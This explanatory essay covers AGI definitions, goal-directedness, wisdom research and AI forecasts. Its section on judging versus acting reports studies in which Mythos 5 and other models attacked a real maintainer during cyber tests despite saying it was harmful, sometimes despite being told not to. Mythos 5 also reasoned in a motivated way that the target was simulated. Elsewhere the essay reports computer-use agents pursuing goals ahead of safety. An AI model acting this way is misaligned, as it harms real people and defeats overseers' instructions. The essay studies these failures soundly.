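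In early 2025 tests of eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, none was fully goal-directed on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

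GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the tower. Having an ability therefore didn't guarantee using it fully. That distinction still applies to newer systems, although these models are old and their scores don't. Agents that work for days on a proof clearly apply their abilities over much longer periods.

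A low score doesn't show that a model has no aims of its own. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short, and that aim would compete with careful measuring. A high score would show agency but not will, because the experimenter set the goal of building a tower. A follow-up, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), adds probes for goal-related information in an agent's internal activity. The agent it tested handled changes well when they left the task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals could distract it.

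Other agents pursue the assigned goal too hard. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested models that operate a computer and found that, on average, they showed "blind goal-directedness" in 80.8% of cases, putting the goal ahead of feasibility or safety. The rate was 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 and at least 84.4% for GPT-5. Presumably no developer wanted this, so agents can persist further than anyone intended even when the goal came from the user.

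### Whether errors become more systematic

If capable models were acquiring stable goals of the wrong kind, one might expect their mistakes to point increasingly in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues tested this by splitting errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. If the right answer is 100, a model that answers 108, 110, 110 and 112 has an average of 110, a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 2. A second model answers 90, 95, 105 and 110. Its average is right, so all its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is about 2% for the first model and 100% for the second.

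The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so harder questions alone can't explain it.

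Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as consistent or less so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser step by step. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

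That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the paper switches between its technical sense of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. According to a later post, *From drift to hot mess failures*, the paper's author has since suggested a narrower label, something like the consistency of errors across samples. The criticism is a good one, because a poor archer can aim steadily at the bull's eye and still scatter arrows widely. Likewise, inconsistent mistakes about chemistry are weak evidence about whether a model has a lasting aim, especially one unrelated to chemistry.

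*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues also set the right answer to almost every task, so they could measure how reliably a model reached a target it was given, but not whether it had chosen one of its own. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve. In that case, greater capability would make a model better at pursuing a bad goal learned in training.

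### The observation that would decide it

Wang and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they gave models free time with a command line and web search. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models also did more. But each session lasted at most ten turns, the prompt invited the models to do as they liked, and nobody checked whether Opus would go back to making fractals while working on a task for someone else.

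A better experiment would compare increasingly capable models, some trained only to answer questions and others trained to complete long tasks. Each would get a series of unrelated jobs, with its notes erased between jobs. Researchers would check whether the same unrequested outcome recurred across jobs, and whether the model worked around obstacles to reach it and did its assigned work less well as a result. Showing a will would also require evidence that the model endorsed that aim or revised it for reasons of its own.

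If the pattern grew stronger with capability in both groups, the goals would come with capability. If it appeared only in the models trained on long tasks, while the question-answering models solved equally hard problems without it, the goals would come from the training, and developers could leave them out.

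## Do intelligence and wisdom come apart in people and in models?

A capable machine with no unwanted goals could still judge badly. The system behind the text box proved the mathematician's theorem but ranked ten open problems no better than chance. Psychologists have tried since about 1990 to measure how often intelligence and wisdom go together in people, and researchers have more recently begun to study the same question in LLMs.

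### How psychologists score wise reasoning

The Berlin wisdom paradigm, developed by a group under the psychologist Paul Baltes, gives people a short dilemma and asks them to think aloud about what one could consider and do. One dilemma reads "A 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away". Trained raters score the answer on five criteria, described in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2022): whether the speaker knows about human life, knows how to deal with its problems, considers the context, tolerates other people's values, and recognises and manages uncertainty.

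Someone who replies only that fifteen is too young would get a low score, even from raters who agree. To give a better answer, they might ask whether the girl is seriously ill or lives where people commonly marry at that age, and admit that the right advice depends on her circumstances.

In Igor Grossmann's test, people read a newspaper article about a conflict between groups, or a letter to an advice column about a private quarrel, and describe how they expect it to unfold. Raters look for six things in their answers, including attention to each side's perspective, awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, and interest in compromise. Most of these resemble the metacognitive strategies that Johnson and colleagues attribute to Daphne and Willa.

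Raters who reward compromise could mark down a person who correctly sees that one side is a bully and should get nothing. But the scores reflect something ordinary readers recognise, since Dong and colleagues report moderate to large correlations between the scores of trained raters and those of untrained raters who use their own idea of wisdom.

Other psychologists use questionnaires, which are cheaper, but wise people may rate themselves modestly because they know their limitations, while foolish people may rate themselves highly because they don't notice theirs. Questionnaires also cover everyday life, whereas a hard dilemma shows how well people can reason when they make an effort.

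### A weak link with intelligence

Dong and colleagues expected the correlation between wisdom and intelligence to be positive but small. Intelligence helps people gather information and learn from experience, but it has no obvious connection with compassion or a willingness to consider opposing views. Earlier findings were mostly consistent with this expectation. Wisdom tended to correlate more strongly with crystallized knowledge than with fluid reasoning, and many studies found no significant correlation.

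The table gives correlations from *How to measure wisdom*, a 2013 comparison of wisdom tests. The Berlin test uses dilemmas, and the other three are questionnaires.

| Wisdom test | Inductive reasoning | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin wisdom paradigm | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | −0.02 | 0.12 |

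Neither of the Berlin correlations was statistically significant. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.10 means that, of two people chosen at random, the better reasoner will give the wiser answer about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The measured correlation between wisdom and intelligence depends partly on how psychologists define wisdom. According to *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, wisdom tests that focus on thinking correlate more strongly with intelligence than those that focus on values or feelings. A psychologist who adds compassion to the definition can therefore expect a weaker correlation.

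Imprecise tests also make correlations look weaker than they are. The usual correction is

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

where a reliability of 1 means that a test has no random error. Dong and colleagues note that different wisdom tests usually correlate with each other at only 0.20 to 0.40. Suppose one treats 0.3 as the reliability of a wisdom test and assumes 0.9 for the intelligence test. An observed correlation of 0.10 then becomes 0.10 / √0.27, or about 0.19. That is nearly twice as large, but the better reasoner would still be the wiser of the two only 56% of the time.

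Wisdom could require a fair amount of intelligence even if the two are only weakly correlated, because nearly everyone in a study may have enough and any extra may make little difference. Similarly, eyesight may barely predict accidents among professional drivers, because people with very poor eyesight aren't hired. Still, the results show that a high intelligence score is poor evidence of wise judgement in people.

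Grossmann and his colleagues found in 2013 that American adults who reasoned more wisely about conflicts tended to be more satisfied with their lives and to have better relationships, while intelligence scores showed no such association. This suggests that wise reasoning is distinct from intelligence, since two measures of the same ability should predict the same things. The study can't establish that wisdom made people happier, because contented people may find it easier to be fair-minded.

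### Clever people with ordinary biases

Intelligence also does little to protect people from some errors of reasoning. In a 2008 experiment by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, American students read about a car that was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles. Some read that it was German and considered whether the United States should ban it. Others read that it was American and considered whether Germany should ban it. The students were more willing to ban the German car, and those with high university entrance scores were just as biased as the rest.

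University students are a fairly select group, which may hide some of the effect of intelligence. Stanovich and West's further explanation was that intelligence helps people override a first reaction once they notice they need to, and nothing in the car problem prompted the students to check whether they were favouring their own country.

Grossmann and Ethan Kross found a related weakness in 2014. People reasoned more wisely about a friend whose partner had been unfaithful than about the same thing happening to themselves. The difference disappeared when they thought about their own case as if it were someone else's. They evidently had the ability but needed prompting to use it on themselves.

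### How LLMs rated the news

Several early studies of judgement in LLMs use questions that experts have already answered. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to decide whether each of 2,286 news sites was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess sites by set rules on accuracy, corrections and ownership.

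The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did less well on the reliable ones, and two models wrongly rated about a third of them as unreliable. The models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites than with sites in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models confused right-wing language with misinformation because the training text often associated the two.

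The models judged the sites' reliability almost as well from the web address alone as from the homepage text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage text and 0.78 with only the web address. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. This suggests that much of each judgement came from what the model had already learned about the site. But a well-informed person can also call the BBC reliable without opening its homepage, so relying on reputation is not always a failure of judgement.

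Loru and colleagues then had 50 people and a set of Gemini agents follow the same procedure. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents usually ranked openness about ownership in their top three, while people often ranked it last and paid more attention to tone and writing quality.

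Loru and colleagues call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge when an answer sounds plausible but nobody has checked it. Their comparison doesn't favor the human method, because on the 27 Italian sites that both groups rated, the volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents' emphasis on ownership was also closer to professional practice, but they were far too suspicious and rejected 77% of the sites that people had trusted.

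The study shows that two judges can agree for different reasons, which matters when conditions change. A model that relies on a newspaper's reputation could go on trusting it after a new owner sacks the reporters. It is less clear that the models lacked judgement, because a list of criteria doesn't reveal how a person or a model reached a verdict. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

### Scores for rationality

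Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, gave LLMs a much wider set of tests from psychology, economics and game theory. The more advanced models of the time, such as GPT-4o, beat the human average on scientific reasoning and on problems with a tempting wrong answer, and were less prone to many common biases. People did better than the models on inductive, deductive and causal reasoning, which surprised the researchers.

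Two of the remaining weaknesses, the bias blind spot and belief bias, bear on wisdom. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see other people's biases but not one's own. Belief bias is the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is true. For example, "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds fine, but the same reasoning would lead to the conclusion that dogs are flowers.

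Some of these tests are weak evidence about a machine. Zhou and colleagues asked models to fill in questionnaires as if they were human participants, and a model that agrees it enjoys hard thinking may only have learned what thoughtful people write. On a questionnaire about risk, the models' answers expressed great concern about every kind of danger, even extreme sports. But when the models were asked which risks they would take, their answers were often less cautious than people's. Even within a questionnaire, a model's stated concern about a danger can be a poor predictor of its choices.

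Most models also scored below people in strategic games, but a low score there doesn't always show poor judgment. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so, they all choose 0. In a real group the average might be 36, so the winning number would be 24 and a perfect reasoner who chose 0 would lose. Zhou and colleagues gave more credit for answers nearer to the theoretical solution, so a player who was good at predicting other people would sometimes have scored worse.

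They also counted cooperation as irrational in games where a player gains by betraying the other, such as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. But they counted it as rational in the part of the benchmark about groups, where the models generally did better than people. A tendency to cooperate could explain some, but not all, of the low scores in the first set of games.

### Knowing when an answer is a guess

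A wise adviser also knows when not to give a firm answer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains an early sign that LLMs can do part of this. Before the final stages of training, GPT-4's confidence on a set of exam questions closely matched how often it was right. After OpenAI trained it to be a helpful assistant, the match was much worse. The model had been able to distinguish good answers from doubtful ones, and the training damaged or hid that ability.

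Ordinary marking schemes can have the same effect. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing earns 0.2 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer would remove this advantage, since 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that the usual way of scoring models encourages them to guess when unsure.

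Better calibration would help the mathematician if the system then labeled its ranking a guess, but it wouldn't help her choose a problem.

### When models call an act harmful and do it anyway

A larger worry is that a model may give the right judgment when asked but ignore it while carrying out a task. The main example has become an incident in which Mythos 5 targeted a real software maintainer during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off.

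Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation for the UK's AI Security Institute. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person who had no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or stopped it and asked it about the target.

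With about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 was an extreme case but not the only one. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the researchers found clear evidence of a gap in three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

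A direct question also draws attention to the danger, which the task may not do. In the runs where models attacked, they mentioned harm to real people or systems in their written reasoning only 11 to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the gap may come from models never raising the question, much as Stanovich and West's students never asked whether they were favouring their own country. This is still a failure of wisdom, which includes noticing a problem without a prompt, as Daphne did when her usual methods didn't suit the patient.

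Sometimes Mythos 5 did raise the question but answered it badly. For example, it noticed that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, and concluded that the maintainer was an AI too. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

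Honest confusion should produce mistakes in both directions, so the one-sidedness suggests another cause. Mythos 5 also made these arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so a simple lack of intelligence is unlikely to be the cause.

### A missing faculty, a training fault or a passing weakness

Researchers could explain the gap between judging and acting in at least three ways, and each leads to a different prediction.

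| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| LLMs lack a faculty of judgement | Judgement keeps failing on unfamiliar cases, whatever the training and however capable the model |
| Training taught good answers but not good conduct on long tasks | Retraining an equally capable model on long tasks closes the gap, including in fields the training left out |
| Models aren't yet capable enough | The gap shrinks as capability grows, with the style of training unchanged |

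An article in Scientific American takes the first view. It says a reader judges a news story using expectations about the source and about how similar events usually unfold. According to the article, LLMs cannot do this, and they match human answers "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that LLMs complete patterns statistically and are not agents that can know things.

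The replayed incident is a problem for the strong version of this view. Mythos 5 usually recognised the harm when asked, and did so more often when it had more evidence. If it had no faculty of judgement, it had some other way of recognising harm that worked fairly well. Brian Cantwell Smith could reply that the model only reckoned which answer was correct, and that its conduct shows it had no commitment to the people concerned. That reply fits the evidence, but a training fault would explain the conduct equally well, unless better training repeatedly failed to change it.

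The third explanation has mixed support. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that attempts to deliver an attack rose from 0% of runs with GPT-5.5 to 7% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% with GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, they rose from 8% with Opus 4.8 to 60% with Mythos 5. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made no attempt, their stated reasons were mostly practical difficulties rather than the harm. More capable models overcome such difficulties more easily, so greater capability could by itself lead to more attempts.

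Anthropic's later models attacked far less, with rates of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. These models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the drop may reflect that suspicion rather than better training or the weakness passing. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret for a different reason, because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the results it was seeing as fabricated.

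A training fault seems the most likely explanation so far. It explains why a model can answer well but act badly, and why its arguments always favour finishing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues also lean towards this explanation, and suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, because they don't know how the companies trained the models, and that all their cases come from cybersecurity.

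None of this would explain why the system behind the text box failed. Its judgement was poor when the mathematician asked for it directly, so training it to act on that judgement would only make it follow a bad ranking of problems more closely. To improve the ranking, a developer would first need examples of good rankings, and it can take decades to find out which problems were worth the time.

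## How the definition changes AGI claims and forecasts

The system behind the text box counts as AGI under some definitions but not others. The same is true of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Two prominent executives said at the time that AGI had arrived.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was vaguer in an interview recorded before the release, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, according to Bu Shuqing's summary for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn.

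Earlier in the year, Brockman had put himself at "70 to 80% there". R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes him as expecting AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This is close to a definition, and someone could test it.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported his declaration on 8 September. Huang had made a similar claim on a podcast in March. The host, Lex Fridman, proposed counting an AI as AGI if it could run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI" (Geo News, 2026). He was thinking of an agent that creates a briefly popular app, and he gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia, so a system could meet this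 standard without being able to build a company like his.

TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'* complains that Huang's September announcement felt like a sales pitch for Nvidia's next chips. He has an interest in the claim, which is a reason to check it but not to think it false. Checking is difficult because, as AGI Society points out, neither executive named a definition, a test or a threshold in September. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

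### Whether language models were general from the start

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs, though barely articulate, were general because people could ask them for almost anything. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced that AGI had arrived, on the grounds that models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

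Agüera y Arcas argues that a system trained to predict the next word in any passage has to pick up grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He therefore suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, language is more separate from other abilities, since someone who loses the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. He replies that an LLM has no such clean division between language and reasoning.

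His argument is a good one for a modest kind of generality, the third of Wang's readings, in which a machine can at least attempt any problem it can represent. But a chatbot that answered every question badly would also be general in this sense, and most people who ask whether AGI has arrived want to know whether the machine can do the work.

### Astra judged by twelve standards

The table judges Astra as OpenAI released it in September. "Untested" means that no published result settles the matter for this model.

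| Standard | What Astra would have to do | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Handle tasks nobody directly trained it for | Met | LLMs already did this in 2023 |
| Chen's group | Do almost all human cognitive tasks when asked | Met, if the group is right about weaker models | The group said in early 2026 that AGI existed |
| Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals in a wide range of environments | No verdict | The formula has no pass mark |
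| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% across ten human abilities | Untested | GPT-5 scored 57% |
| ARC Prize | Learn any human skill as efficiently as a person | Untested beyond games | Up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most valuable work | Probably not met | 59.3% on office tasks, 41.4% on workflows |
| Brockman, earlier in 2026 | Do almost any intellectual task on a computer | Probably not met | 72.6% on a test of computer use |
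| Fridman | Run a company worth a billion dollars | Untested | Huang's answer in March concerned earlier agents |
| Aguirre's full AGI | Match the most capable people without help or oversight | Probably not met | The same office and workflow scores |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Understand and control itself to a reasonable degree | Untested | No agreed test exists |
| Wisdom, as Johnson and colleagues define it | Reason well about intractable problems | Untested | Its conduct in simulated attacks is hard to interpret |
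| Will | Set, endorse or revise lasting goals | Untested | Users still supply most goals |

Astra clearly passes only two of these standards, and the people who hold those two think earlier models had already passed. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that AGI arrived with Astra. Someone who thinks Astra was the first AGI needs a definition that includes it but excludes its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Brockman and Huang didn't offer one.

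The three verdicts of "probably not met" depend on scores that OpenAI published. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares them with the company's charter. In OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while its predecessor took 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. This is a clear gain in autonomy, but the charter's definition requires both autonomy and outperforming people, and these percentages come without a human score for comparison. Still, a system that scores 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows is unlikely to outperform people at most valuable work, especially since the charter doesn't exclude physical jobs such as nursing and plumbing.

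AGI Society compared Astra with a much longer list of proposed tests, some of them decades old. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. The list also includes the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Developers have little reason to run old tests on each new model, so a general claim about AGI can go untested for years while scores on newer benchmarks keep rising.

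Two founders of the field were unconvinced by today's models, for different reasons. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would read far less than people do and learn much better from it, which is close to Chollet's view. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. By most definitions, the first point counts strongly in Astra's favor, because few adults could do everything Goertzel does. In asking for a creative spark, he goes beyond the "reasonable degree of self-understanding" that he and Pennachin required in 2007.

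### Ten tasks that two opponents agreed on

Forecasters can avoid later arguments over what counts as AGI by choosing tasks in advance. Gary Marcus, a sceptic about LLMs, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did this on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. They listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be "strong evidence" of generality. Brundage will donate $20,000 to charity if AI hasn't succeeded at eight by the end of 2027, and Marcus will donate $2,000 if it has. At those stakes, the bet is fair to Brundage only if AI's chance of success is at least 20/22, or 91%.

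Four are tasks one might expect an ordinary adult to do, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, or learning the basics of almost any video game within a few hours. Two need an expert: writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of reliable code from a plain description. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-level books, writing Oscar-level screenplays, making Nobel-level discoveries, and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

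In the bet between Marcus and Brundage, a machine that succeeds at all six of the easier tasks must still succeed at two of the hardest four. Nearly every human would fail this test, as one commenter noted when he called those achievements close to superintelligence. The bet therefore sets a demanding standard for AGI, though Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

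On the day Astra was released, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He thought the model was impressive but expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its internal model had produced a Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra had helped to formalise and check. The proof and its formalisation are relevant to two of the hardest tasks. However, the discovery task allows little or no human involvement, and the formalising task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

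The result could now depend on the easier tasks, which are hard to do reliably. A model might prove a famous theorem and still make up a scene when summarizing a film. Live Science quotes an early tester at a legal AI company who said that Astra picks out unsupported assumptions like a discerning lawyer. His praise appeared in OpenAI's own announcement and doesn't measure how often Astra invents legal cases.

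The judges have wide discretion and may take months to decide, so even this careful bet leaves room for argument. At one point, 54 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. They also gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030. The two forecasts are compatible because Brundage needs eight successes and his deadline is two years earlier.

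Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to judging generality by success on fixed sets of tasks. They hold that the original idea was robust competence that transfers to new situations. The ten tasks are also a fixed set, but most of them allow endless new examples, such as a film that nobody has seen and that no developer could have trained a model on.

### Two survey questions, 69 years apart

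The wording of a definition affects forecasts as much as it affects verdicts. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it called full automation of labour. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites median answers of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

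An occupation consists largely of tasks. If machines could do every task that a dentist does, it is hard to see why it would take another 69 years before they could do dentistry. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible. The researchers who ran the survey could not explain it either, but thought that if both questions describe the same event, the gap would be an effect of framing.

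One possible reason is that "task" suggests something with a beginning and an end, such as filling a tooth, while "dentist" suggests a person who also calms a frightened child and notices that a patient has stopped looking after himself. The first question may have led researchers to think of skill and the second to think of judgement, though the survey didn't test this explanation. Either way, quoting only one of the two dates as the experts' forecast for AGI makes the forecast seem more settled than it is.

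A newer survey includes a milestone that leaves less room for interpretation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI did so 21 months after the survey. A precise question makes errors clear, but it doesn't make forecasts more accurate.

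### Weaker and stronger AGI on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI itself. For the weaker one, a single system must pass a typed Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, and score at least 90% on a test of identifying what ambiguous pronouns refer to. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

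The stronger question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, score highly on a broad set of academic exams, and correctly solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The system must also control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car by following the assembly instructions. Throughout 2025, forecasters' median dates for the two questions were several years apart.

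Astra may be far beyond the required level in exams and programming, but a language model without a capable robot body cannot build the car. Someone who learns that forecasters expect "AGI" in a certain year might reasonably take this as a forecast about thinking, when part of the delay comes from robotics. The weaker question relies on the Loebner Prize, which no longer takes place, so a model could be easily good enough to pass without anyone holding the test. Neither question requires wisdom or a will.

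### Forecasts that avoid the word

Many forecasters now prefer narrower milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, which covers a round of new forecasts from November 2026, Mowshowitz separates AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do all digital tasks. He put the chance of the first in 2027 at a little under 50%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought it more likely, but both sides knew they were forecasting the same event.

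A forecast can lose precision when it reaches a wider audience. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) says the AI Futures Project, best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicts AGI, which the article describes as AI that surpasses human performance "across a meaningful range of tasks". AI might already meet that definition, since it surpasses humans at chess, Go and predicting protein structure. The same article reports that in February 2026 the forecasters moved their AGI forecast later, to between 2029 and 2032, because progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they expected. By November they had moved to earlier dates, following an outside report on how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating.

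### Two ways to misjudge a machine

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiology would no longer be a profession within five years, because computers would be better at reading scans. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece against regulation, quotes his explanation of what went wrong. He had based his view of the whole occupation on one former student, a radiologist who didn't much like people and spent all his time interpreting scans.

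Hinton had judged a job by a single skill, reading scans. People make the same error when they conclude that a machine is generally competent because it calculates or remembers well. Hinton was broadly right about the skill, since he estimates that US authorities have approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans. But he gave another reason for his failed forecast, unrelated to competence, which is that hospitals did more scans when they became cheaper to read.

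The proof of the Riemann hypothesis invites the same error on a larger scale. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond fields like mathematics and programming. AI models might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The article leaves the question open, which is reasonable because proving a theorem doesn't test whether a model can handle tasks with no single correct answer, such as planning an event for relatives who want different things.

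The opposite mistake is to expect little of a machine because it lacks will or wisdom. This is an easy mistake to make because people who achieve great things usually want to achieve them and choose their problems well. But the mathematician's system needed neither quality to prove her theorem, because she had already chosen the problem and wanted it solved. LLMs may not count as AGI if the term requires persistent goals, but that is no reason to expect them to do badly on the next problem someone gives them.

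Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, is a milder case. In March 2025 he mocked exaggerated predictions about AI, and the discussion led to a bet on whether AI could write a paper good enough for a prestigious mathematical journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026. He underestimated AI's mathematical skill, but nothing suggests that he thought a good paper required a will.

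### Todd's scoring of the forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and a reader who expected anything they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

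| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
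| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

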